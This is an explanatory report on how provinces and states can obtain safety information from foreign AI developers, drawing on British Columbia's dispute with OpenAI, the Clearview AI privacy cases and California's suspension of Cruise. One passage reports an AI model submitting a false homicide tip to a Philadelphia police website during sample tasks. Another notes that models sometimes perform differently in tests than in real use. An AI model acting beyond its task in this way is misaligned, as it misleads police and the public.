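# What provinces and states can do when a foreign AI company withholds safety information

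## What the companies know and what a province or state may demand

Safety-relevant information means the facts an AI developer holds that bear on preventing, investigating or assessing serious harm. It includes threats that users type into a chatbot, malfunctions, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the company's rules for responding to any of these. Subnational governments, such as Canadian provinces, US states and German Länder, have practical reasons to want this information because they run or oversee much of the policing, schooling and health care that respond to harm.

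Few provinces and states have a large AI developer at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that independent experts write for governments, attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. It also describes an "information asymmetry" between developers and outsiders. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed on internal tests, while outsiders often do not. Most provinces and states would have to get this information from companies based outside their borders. The fullest test so far of what they can do about it is British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI, the California company behind ChatGPT, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026.

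### Four kinds of information

The most urgent kind of information concerns a user who may hurt someone. Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several evenings that he means to attack his old workplace, and asks when the shifts change. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such conversations on its own service. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff read it in context. A small share of cases then gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Until then, the company has information about the user that the police may not have.

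A duty to report known incidents does not cover those a company has yet to discover. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the California developer Anthropic, was working through sample tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, offering information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) dates the notice to October 7. The police had therefore held the tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic itself discovered this batch of incidents only in late September, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House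 AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), so such a duty would have shortened the delay by only a week or two.

Developers also test whether a model could help someone do great damage. Anthropic's public *System Card* (2025) for the same Haiku model covers, among other things, its potential for misuse in producing dangerous weapons. It is harder for outsiders to learn about models that a company uses only internally, which the *International AI Safety Report* notes are often more capable than the ones on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Models sometimes do worse in a test than they do elsewhere, and a good benchmark score does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, so a government that has the test results will usually want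 the incident records as well.

Finally, a company has internal rules for making safety decisions, such as when to call the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it had shut down the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, after automated detection and human review, but had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to police. Without the full criteria and the record of how staff applied them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rules were flawed or staff misapplied them, and those problems call for different remedies.

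### How a government finds out

A government can learn such facts in six main ways, and in most of them somebody else decides whether it learns anything.

The simplest way for a province or state to learn what a company knows is voluntary notice, which the company controls. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces a 2023 promise by leading developers to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities and other risks. Later promises are not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which says the company will "aim to share" evaluation results and mitigation plans with "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk, subject to confidentiality and proprietary concerns. The evaluators gave that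 wording half marks because it was vague. The wording also lets the company decide which authorities are appropriate, and a province may not be among them.

A legislature can require companies to report instead of leaving the choice to them, as California and New York have done for the most advanced models. Lawmakers then control what goes into the report and who reads it, but the company still decides first whether an event fits the law's definition.

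Police forces and national governments are a third source of information, and they control what they pass on. After Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the officials did not make clear what the penalty for failing to disclose would be. The officials did say that they expected companies to cooperate with state as well as federal law enforcement, which gives Pennsylvania some help but does not help British Columbia. Washington also asks developers for previews of powerful models before release, under a voluntary testing framework that officials completed in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The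 framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A national government can therefore know a good deal about a model that its own states cannot find out.

Governments can learn what a company knows from its employees and the press, but they cannot control when this happens. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had raised alarms internally about threats that the company had not passed to the police. The item relies on unnamed sources and is weak evidence of what happened inside OpenAI, but it illustrates how such information can become public. Disclosure depends on an employee taking the risk of speaking and an editor deciding to publish. Governments can influence these decisions only slightly, mainly by protecting whistleblowers.

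Outside researchers can examine any product they can use, but they have no access to a company's chat logs or unreleased models without the company's permission. They also cannot build a copy to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to release. Anthropic, for instance, published the transcript of a cybersecurity incident involving one of its models so that others could build on its analysis.

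In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence, a stage known as discovery, and a judge settles disputes over what they must share. The judge may also seal documents so that the government suing can read them but the public cannot. British Columbia sued in California in September 2026, and its attorney general announced that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Such lawsuits are slow and generally start after the harm has occurred.

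### Who may make which laws

A province's power to demand information depends first on its country's constitution. The Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982* gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law, including criminal procedure. Provincial legislatures make the law on "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, liability for injuries and most consumer protection. They are also responsible for the administration of justice in the province, and may punish breaches of their own laws with fines or imprisonment. A province therefore cannot amend the criminal code to make it a crime for a company to stay silent about a threat, but it can require disclosure as part of a consumer protection or privacy law and fine a company that disobeys.

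Provinces have gone furthest on privacy. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec each have a privacy law for private businesses, which Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* (2026) describes as "substantially similar" to the federal one. One company can therefore answer to several regulators over the same conduct. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal commissioner and the three provincial ones each tested OpenAI's practices against their own statutes.

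US states start with broader authority because they have a general power to protect health and safety and need no specific grant for each subject. However, a valid federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. German Länder have less freedom to legislate in this area but a larger supervisory role, since their data protection authorities oversee most private companies under EU and federal law.

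### Application, decision and enforcement

"The province has no power over that company" can mean that the province's law does not apply to the company, that the province's courts and regulators may not decide the matter, or that nobody can enforce their decision where the company keeps its people, records and money. Criminal Notebook's *Jurisdiction of the Courts*, an online guide to Canadian law, calls these kinds of power prescriptive, adjudicative and enforcement jurisdiction. A province can have two of them and still be unable to obtain the company's documents.

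Larkwood, an invented company with its only office in Oregon, sells a homework chatbot to 4,000 families in a Canadian province. The chatbot tells three children to mix cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined, and one of the children ends up in hospital. The province's consumer regulator issues a production order, which legally requires Larkwood to hand over its records of similar answers and of the tests it ran before release.

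The regulator has a strong argument that the province's law applies to Larkwood. The company designed and ran the product in Oregon, but its thousands of paying households and the injured child are in the province. The idea that a law may reach outside conduct because of its local effects is old. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential American summary of the law between countries, a country may, within limits, regulate conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect within its territory". Canadian courts ask whether a province has a "real and substantial connection" to the company or activity. The regulator's argument would be weak if the only connection were a single resident who had tried the chatbot while on holiday in Portland.

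The regulator may decide only if its statute gives it power over this kind of company and this kind of document, and if it has treated Larkwood fairly. Larkwood can ask a provincial court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the regulator kept within its powers and acted reasonably. British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) works under this arrangement. Its *Orders* describes the office's orders as legally binding, enforceable by a court and open to judicial review. Large US companies regularly seek such review. Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* lists Clearview AI, Facebook and OpenAI among the companies that have disputed Canadian commissioners' jurisdiction. OpenAI went to court again in October 2026 over the British Columbia commissioner's demand for documents about Tumbler Ridge, as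 The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

Suppose Larkwood loses its challenge and still sends nothing. A provincial court can declare it in contempt, but the province's sheriffs have no authority in Oregon, and at home they have no office to search and no bank account to seize. The regulator could ask an Oregon court for help, but that court would apply its own law, and courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The province can reach only what Larkwood has or wants inside its borders: its subscription income, the chance to keep selling there, and perhaps a contract with a school board. If Larkwood had a sales office in the provincial capital, with a manager and a bank account, enforcement would be far easier, though the arguments about whether the law applies and whether the regulator may decide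 would hardly change.

It also matters whether a "foreign" company is from another state or another country. American lawyers call a company from another state a "foreign corporation", although "out-of-state" is clearer. If Larkwood's customers lived in Idaho, the US Constitution would generally oblige Oregon's courts to honour a final judgment from an Idaho court, but it does not oblige them to honour a Canadian one. However, Congress could displace Idaho's statute, but not a Canadian province's. Anthropic was an out-of-state company to the police in Philadelphia, whereas OpenAI is based in a different country from British Columbia.

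### Lawful reasons to refuse

A company that withholds information may be obeying the law rather than hiding something. User privacy is the most common reason for withholding in disputes over chat records. People write to chatbots about violence because they are frightened, are writing a novel, or have just read the news, and a company that handed over every such conversation would expose many harmless people. Privacy statutes often forbid disclosure without a legal basis.

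Trade secrets are another ground for withholding information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep details of their training data private, including intellectual property, competition and model security. It adds that secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Companies sometimes withhold information because the people affected ask them to. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the government agencies in its October disclosures unnamed at the request of some of the affected parties. Police may also want evidence kept confidential so that publicity does not harm an investigation or trial.

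Obeying a province's order can require a company to break another country's law. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when certain service providers may disclose the content of users' messages, and an order from a Canadian regulator does not by itself lift those limits. Criminal investigators usually get such evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities obtain evidence for another's investigation. National governments operate these treaties, so a province has to go through its national government, and a regulator investigating a privacy complaint may not be able to use them at all.

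None of these reasons covers everything a government might ask for. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold a chat history but a very weak one to withhold the written rule on when to call the police. Trade secrecy is generally a better reason to withhold the rule than the chat history. A murder investigation may justify silence about one user's messages, but hardly about a weapons test the company ran the year before. A government can also meet some objections by narrowing its request, either by accepting files with users' names blacked out or by promising that only the regulator will read them. If a province asks for the rule, the test results and the messages separately, it is harder for the company to refuse all three with an objection that applies to only one.

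## 2017 to February 2026: how provincial law came to reach companies with no local office

A Canadian province may regulate an outside company only if it has a "real and substantial connection" to what the company does. Before the internet, courts looked mainly for physical signs, such as a head office, staff or assets in the province. Between 2017 and 2026, courts, mainly in British Columbia, largely stopped requiring such signs in cases about a search engine, a classified-advertising site and a facial recognition database. Their rulings settled that provincial law applies to many companies with no local office, but left provinces with few ways to enforce it against them.

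### Where the test came from

The modern test for applying provincial law to out-of-province companies began with *Unifund* (2003). An Ontario insurer had paid benefits to an Ontario couple hurt in a road accident in British Columbia, and it sought reimbursement from British Columbia's public insurer under Ontario's insurance statute. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the statute did not apply to the public insurer, because the accident had happened in British Columbia and the public insurer sold no insurance in Ontario.

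Justice Iyer (2026), in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, set out the principles that judges have drawn from that case. A province's law cannot apply to matters that lack a sufficient connection to the province. Whether a connection is sufficient depends on how the province, the subject of the law and the outside company relate to one another. In applying its law, the province must also respect other jurisdictions ("order") and treat the outside company fairly. Judges apply these principles flexibly, so a weak connection might be enough for a securities law but not for an insurance law. A province's law can apply even if another place has a stronger connection, provided the province's own connection is real and substantial.

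In *Sharp* (2023), the Supreme Court used the *Unifund* test to let a province apply its law to people outside its borders. Quebec's securities regulator had pursued four British Columbia residents over an alleged "pump and dump", in which promoters talk up a share and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. The residents argued that Quebec's law could not apply to them. The court held that it could. It also saw no problem with several regulators acting against one scheme, and adopted the Ontario Securities Commission's description of this overlap as "a feature, not a flaw".

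### Google and the worldwide order

Equustek, a small British Columbia maker of industrial networking equipment, sued a former distributor, Datalink, for passing off Equustek's products as its own. Datalink ignored the court's orders, left the province and kept selling online. In 2014 Justice Fenlon ordered Google, which was not a party to the lawsuit, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

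Google, which had no servers, offices or resident staff in British Columbia, objected that it was not present there. Fenlon pointed out that it sold advertising to customers in the province, including Datalink, whose advertisements it was still running when she heard the case. When Google complained that every country could then claim power over its search engine, she answered that this "flows as a natural consequence of Google doing business on a global scale". In 2015 the Court of Appeal added a second reason, which mattered a good deal later. Google's web crawler, the software that reads and indexes websites, was gathering data in the province, and that was a key part of Google's business.

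At the Supreme Court of Canada, Google no longer contested jurisdiction and challenged only the order's worldwide scope. It lost 7–2 in June 2017. Datalink made most of its sales outside Canada, so an order limited to google.ca would have helped Equustek little.

Google then sued Equustek in federal court in California. Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in November 2017 and made his ruling permanent the next month. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's material, so he did not need to decide whether the order also violated the American right to free speech. He heard only Google's side because Equustek did not appear.

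Google cited this ruling when it asked the British Columbia court to lift its order. The court refused in 2018. The judge reasoned that Davila had decided Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States, but had not found that American law prohibited Google from obeying it. Google therefore remained under the Canadian order, and it had offices in Ontario and Quebec and a large Canadian advertising business to protect. A company with less to lose in Canada might have chosen to disobey.

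The California ruling is a weaker precedent against a province that wants safety information than it may look, because Section 230 concerns other people's content. A demand for an AI developer's own test results or its written rule on calling the police does not treat the developer as a publisher, so the developer would need another objection.

### A police order to Craigslist

*British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell*, which the province's Court of Appeal decided in January 2018, dealt directly with obtaining records. Police applied for a production order under the Criminal Code to get details identifying the person behind a posting on Craigslist, a California classified-advertising site with no physical presence in the province. A provincial court judge refused because he thought he had no power to make such an order against a company with only a virtual presence in British Columbia.

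The Court of Appeal disagreed. Craigslist did business with people in the province, and a company can be present in more than one place. The judges saw no good reason to distinguish a physical presence from a virtual one when so much commerce happens online. The order would require Craigslist, as a company subject to the court, to deliver documents it controlled, wherever it stored them. It would not send Canadian officers to search anything in California. The court accepted that enforcing such an order might be difficult, but treated that as a separate question from whether a judge could make it.

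*Brecknell* binds judges only in British Columbia, and a provincial court judge in Newfoundland and Labrador declined to follow it the same year. The company in *Brecknell* was also still doing business in British Columbia, and a company that had left would be a harder case.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube and converts each into a numerical description, without the consent of the people pictured. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and receive matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. The database held about three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion by 2023.

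In early 2020, after press reports that Clearview was selling to Canadian police, the federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec opened a joint investigation. Clearview left the Canadian market that July. The commissioners reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete the ones it had. *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law* (Thompson and Macklin, 2026) recounts that Clearview offered to stay out of Canada for another 18 months but said it could not delete Canadians' images because it could not tell from a photograph alone who was Canadian.

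The federal commissioner could not issue orders, so the provinces pursued the case. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner prohibited Clearview from offering its service in the province. He also ordered it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial data from people in British Columbia without their consent and to delete what it already held. Alberta and Quebec made similar orders.

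During litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block clients from searching those it already had. Before the order, the British Columbia commissioner asked about doing the same for his province. Clearview replied that it could not, and did not say why. Its agreement in Illinois is a reason to doubt the claim of impossibility unless the company can explain the difference.

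The British Columbia Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2024. Clearview produced no count of British Columbians in its database, and the judge did not require one. Torys' *Saving face(s)* (2025) quotes her reasoning that social media sites are so common that they "undoubtedly have hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of users" in the province. She concluded that copying from those sites was business activity in British Columbia.

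Alberta's Court of King's Bench also found in May 2025 that provincial privacy law reached Clearview, but it gave the company a partial victory. WeirFoulds' *Breaking boundaries* explains that Justice Feasby found parts of the law infringed freedom of expression because they restricted the use of publicly available material too tightly. The order survived because Clearview had no reasonable purpose for what it did with the faces, but a province that takes a foreign company to court over one order can end up with a narrower statute. Geist (2025) thought the decision had "big implications" for generative AI, since AI developers also train their models on material copied from public websites.

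On 18 February 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal. Justice Iyer considered the company's conduct before and after July 2020 separately. Before then, Clearview had marketed its service in the province, which was plainly enough for provincial law to apply. Clearview argued that a province's law binds a company only while it is active there. Iyer disagreed, holding that a regulator may make orders, including orders about the future, because of what a company did while it was in the province. She quoted Feasby's remark that the rule of law would mean little if a company "could escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction".

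The period after July 2020 was harder, because Clearview had no customers in the province and was only collecting data. The company relied on a 2004 Supreme Court case about music downloads, which listed the locations of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the end user as relevant connections. Iyer gave these factors less weight because, she wrote, people now upload and download from anywhere and some servers are virtual.

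Iyer then considered the three parts of the relationship. On the first, Clearview called its collection in British Columbia incidental because its software gathered faces regardless of location. Iyer concluded that access to the province was essential to the business, because it depended on gathering faces from everywhere and Clearview said it could not leave British Columbia out. Second, the subject of the law was privacy, a right that Canadian courts treat as close to constitutional. Third, if the law did not apply, any company that gathered personal information with a global search engine would be immune from it.

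Clearview replied that a single photograph of one British Columbian would then be enough for the province's law to apply. Iyer answered that the case was about the systematic collection of billions of images for profit, and she did not decide whether a single photograph would be enough. She also relied on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Sharp* to reject the objection that many governments would end up regulating the same company.

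The reasoning applies readily to a chatbot company such as OpenAI, whose users in British Columbia type their words directly into its product, a closer tie than Clearview had after 2020. However, the connection has to be relevant to the law the province is using. A privacy statute can plausibly cover a resident's chat history and the rules for handling it. A laboratory test of whether a model can help design a weapon may contain no British Columbian's personal information, and a province that wanted the results would need another statute with its own connection to the test. The British Columbia commissioner's 2026 order to OpenAI therefore had a stronger legal basis where it concerned a resident's data.

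### Whether Clearview has obeyed

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal. It filed its reply on 1 June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), and the court had not ruled by 4 June. Meanwhile, the Court of Quebec upheld that province's finding that its law applied to Clearview. Mach (2026) reported in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* that on 4 December the Alberta Court of Appeal did the same for Alberta's law. The Alberta judges relied partly on the fact that Clearview had built its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' images.

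Clearview has stayed out of Canada since July 2020, which satisfies the first part of British Columbia's order. The commissioner also ordered it to delete faces, but the Court of Appeal's judgment, more than four years later, mentions no deletion, and the company was still telling the judges that it could not restrict its crawler by place. Clearview has a strong motive to resist, as *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that it argued in a parallel dispute with Britain's privacy regulator that an order to delete data could end its business.

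"Best efforts" also leaves a province dependent on what the company tells it. Clearview objected that the phrase was too vague to enforce. Iyer upheld it because it would make Clearview engage with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do. But Clearview knows far better than the commissioner what its software can do, and he would need technical records in the United States to prove that the company had fallen short.

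### Suing the right company

Two months after the *Clearview* ruling, Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) discussed it alongside another recent decision of the same court. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. Ware*, a customer tried to bring a class action against several companies in the Airbnb group, alleging that the law prohibited them from offering short-term rentals. The trial judge had considered the American parent, Airbnb, Inc., together with Airbnb Canada Inc. The Court of Appeal held that she should have examined each company's connection to the province separately.

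Airbnb, Inc. stayed in the case because it had made contracts with British Columbia guests before the end of June 2014. The court dismissed the case against Airbnb Canada, which had advertised in the province on behalf of other group companies, because nobody had shown that it was a party to the contracts or did anything else relevant to the claims.

*Ware* concerned whether a court may hear a lawsuit, and the test for whether a regulator's statute applies is slightly different. The same practical problem can arise for regulators, though, because AI developers also operate through several companies, and the one that signs contracts with users may not be the one that runs the tests or keeps the logs. A Canadian subsidiary might have an office and a bank account that a province could reach, but neither the documents nor any legal responsibility for them.

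### What a province can do when the company still refuses

If British Columbia's commissioner concludes that Clearview has not made its best efforts, the company could be fined up to $100,000 under the province's Personal Information Protection Act, which makes disobeying his order an offence. Quebec's maximum fine is $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but either province would still have to collect the money.

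American courts generally will not collect a foreign penalty. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and the principle still holds. California's statute for enforcing foreign money judgments, like those of most US states, excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. Judges look at what a payment is for as well as what the foreign court called it. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a claim based on a French award of €2 million to proceed. Although French law imposed the sum for disobeying a court order, the court did not treat it as a penalty because it was payable to a private copyright owner and did not punish a wrong against the public.

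Compensation is therefore easier to enforce abroad than a fine. Once a commissioner's order becomes final, British Columbia's act lets people affected by the order sue the company for actual harm. A judgment in their favour would be a private debt, which a California court could enforce if the British Columbia court had proper jurisdiction and the proceedings were fair. However, the judgment would not make the company hand over any documents, and few people could quantify the harm of being in Clearview's database.

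California's statute does not cover an order to hand over records, because such an order is not a money judgment. A separate federal law lets an American judge order someone in the judge's district to produce evidence for a foreign proceeding. The judge may refuse, and a privacy commissioner would first have to show that an investigation counts as a proceeding before a "tribunal".

Within its borders, a province can pursue a company's local assets and income, but Clearview avoided most of this by leaving Canada. It has no Canadian subscriptions to intercept, and a ban on selling in British Columbia has little effect unless it tries to return. Torys reports that Clearview has said it intends to do so eventually. A chatbot company with many paying users in the province has much more to lose.

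Canadian provinces mostly cannot block a service because telecommunications is under federal jurisdiction. Quebec passed a law in 2016 requiring internet providers to block unlicensed gambling sites, but its Court of Appeal confirmed in 2021 that the province had no power to require this. Courts can sometimes order blocking in a particular lawsuit, as the Federal Court did in 2019 against a pirate television service. Blocking would not have hindered Clearview anyway, because its crawler takes British Columbians' pictures from Facebook whether or not anyone in the province visits Clearview's site.

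A province could also prosecute the company or, where the statute allows it, a manager. Extradition from the United States generally requires a crime punishable in both countries by more than a year in prison, which rules out offences that carry only a fine. A manager charged with such an offence therefore faces little risk if they never travel to Canada.

Even much larger governments have had trouble with Clearview. Britain's privacy regulator fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. In October 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether the regulator had the power to do so (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

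### The police route

Police have better tools than a privacy regulator, but the province does not control most of them because criminal procedure and dealings with foreign governments are federal matters.

An investigation would normally start with a production order. To get one, an officer swears to a judge that there are reasonable grounds to believe someone has committed or will commit an offence, and that a named company has documents that will provide evidence of it. A company that disobeys the order without a lawful excuse faces a fine of up to $250,000. After *Brecknell*, police in British Columbia can obtain a production order against a developer with no Canadian office.

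The Stored Communications Act limits an American company's disclosure of message content, even in response to an order from Canadian police or a regulator. The act is much looser about other records, such as a user's name, internet address and login times, which a company may give to a foreign police force if it chooses. Police in *Brecknell* wanted these other records. A suspect's questions to a chatbot would count as content, if the act covers chatbots at all. Congress passed it in 1986 with e-mail and remote data storage in mind. A court ruled on the act in December 2026 in the California litigation against OpenAI.

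The act has an emergency exception. A company that believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury may disclose messages without a warrant to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as an American federal, state or local body. A cautious company with evidence of a planned attack in Canada might therefore call the FBI and leave it to alert the Canadian police, which would delay the warning. The exception also permits disclosure without requiring it, so a company that sees the danger and stays silent has not broken the act, and police who do not know about the conversation cannot ask for it.

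Once the emergency has passed, Canadian police who need the messages themselves usually have to use Canada's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, in force since 1990. They send a request to the federal Department of Justice in Ottawa, which reviews it and forwards it to the US Department of Justice. An American prosecutor then asks a judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause under American law, and serves it on the company. The records come back the same way. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. That delay may be tolerable for a murder trial, but the process is too slow to help police prevent a shooting.

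Congress created a faster alternative in the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act lets the US government make agreements under which a partner country's police can send their own orders directly to American companies, free of the Stored Communications Act's limits. Britain's agreement came into force in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The act is better known in Canada for its other half, under which American authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), British Columbia's privacy commissioner, Michael Harvey, warned that this can include Canadians' data on servers in Canada.

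Canada and the United States announced negotiations on a CLOUD Act agreement in March 2022 and had not concluded them when the Canadian government introduced Bill C-2 in June 2025. An agreement would let police in British Columbia obtain a suspect's messages with a Canadian judge's order and no treaty request. It would not help the province's privacy commissioner, because the CLOUD Act limits such orders to serious crime.

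Bill C-2 contained "lawful access" rules, which govern how police and intelligence agencies obtain data from communications companies. One rule would have let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign provider for a subscriber's identity and for data about the routing of messages, but not for the messages themselves. Privacy groups attacked the bill, and in October 2025 the government moved many of its border and immigration measures into a separate bill, leaving the lawful access rules in C-2. The dispute was still going in November 2026, by then over Bill C-22. An episode of Geist's podcast that month discussed why Signal, the encrypted messaging service, might leave Canada over the bill's rules on encryption and on keeping metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when.

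## October 2023 onward: permits as a way to enforce disclosure

Clearview kept its database while it fought British Columbia's order in court. A company that needs a permit is in a weaker position because the government can stop it from operating during the dispute. The company also has to satisfy the government before it starts operating, so officials learn a good deal before anything has gone wrong. Where the permit rules allow suspension for a misleading or incomplete answer, the regulator can suspend a company that withholds information without first collecting a fine or winning a lawsuit.

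California used these powers in October 2023 against Cruise, a robotaxi company. Cruise was based in San Francisco and General Motors (GM) owned most of it, so the case shows how a permit can enforce disclosure, but not whether this works against a foreign company.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise needed permission from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate driverless cars and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The CPUC's permit required Cruise to send the commission every report that the DMV's rules called for, including collision reports.

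On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise staff met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. The California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise's spokesperson insisted staff had shown the complete video several times, but that the Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account.

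According to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), Cruise also omitted the dragging when one of its employees described the collision to a commission analyst by telephone on 3 October. The commission asked for video two days later and received the full version on 19 October.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives grounds that include both the performance of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. In the order, the department treated the omission as a danger in itself, because without the missing information it was harder to judge in time whether the cars were safe. The department gave both grounds together, so nobody can tell whether it would have suspended a company that had hidden a less alarming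 accident.

Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not lift the suspension, and police could impound any driverless test car that stayed on the road. The suspension would last until Cruise satisfied the department that it had fixed the problems, so the burden of any delay fell on the company rather than the regulator. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

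### The company's own investigation

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension, though no regulator had ordered an inquiry on the scale the firm undertook. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise filed their report with the commission in January (Cruise, 2024).

The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company met the DMV. Staff had planned to play the full video and wait for questions. A poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, they asked no questions, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone. The company had sent the full video to the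 federal road safety agency within hours, and had discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police and fire departments that afternoon.

There are reasons to be careful with that finding. The lawyers interviewed no regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. They worked for Cruise and GM, and *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) notes that they quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included none of GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned a written report to the federal agency rather than the meeting with the DMV, but it is hard to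 reconcile with the explanation that the internet connection simply failed.

### The penalties and the end of the business

The DMV sanctioned Cruise by suspending its permits. The commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, after Cruise had first offered $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) described the fine as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. San Francisco's transport agency wanted an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for, according to SFist (2024).

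The federal penalties were larger. Under a *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million over two crash reports that omitted the dragging. It also agreed to report regularly for two years on its fleet, software updates and traffic violations. In the criminal case, Cruise was fined $500,000 and entered a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if it broke the terms.

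These three fines come to about $2.1 million. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). A company spending on that scale could easily have paid the fines, but it could not carry paying passengers without a permit.

California's suspension very probably made Cruise harder to save. Within three months of the crash, Cruise had halted its driverless service nationwide, recalled its cars, cut about a quarter of its staff and lost most of its senior leaders. But GM attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and did not mention the suspension, so it would be too strong to say that California closed Cruise down.

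A permit also gives the regulator only the information its conditions require. Opponents of the commission's August 2023 decision to let Cruise expand complained that the commission already knew of more than 50 times driverless cars had obstructed emergency crews, yet had not required Cruise to track or report such incidents. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* later required more detail on incidents and on cars that stop in traffic.

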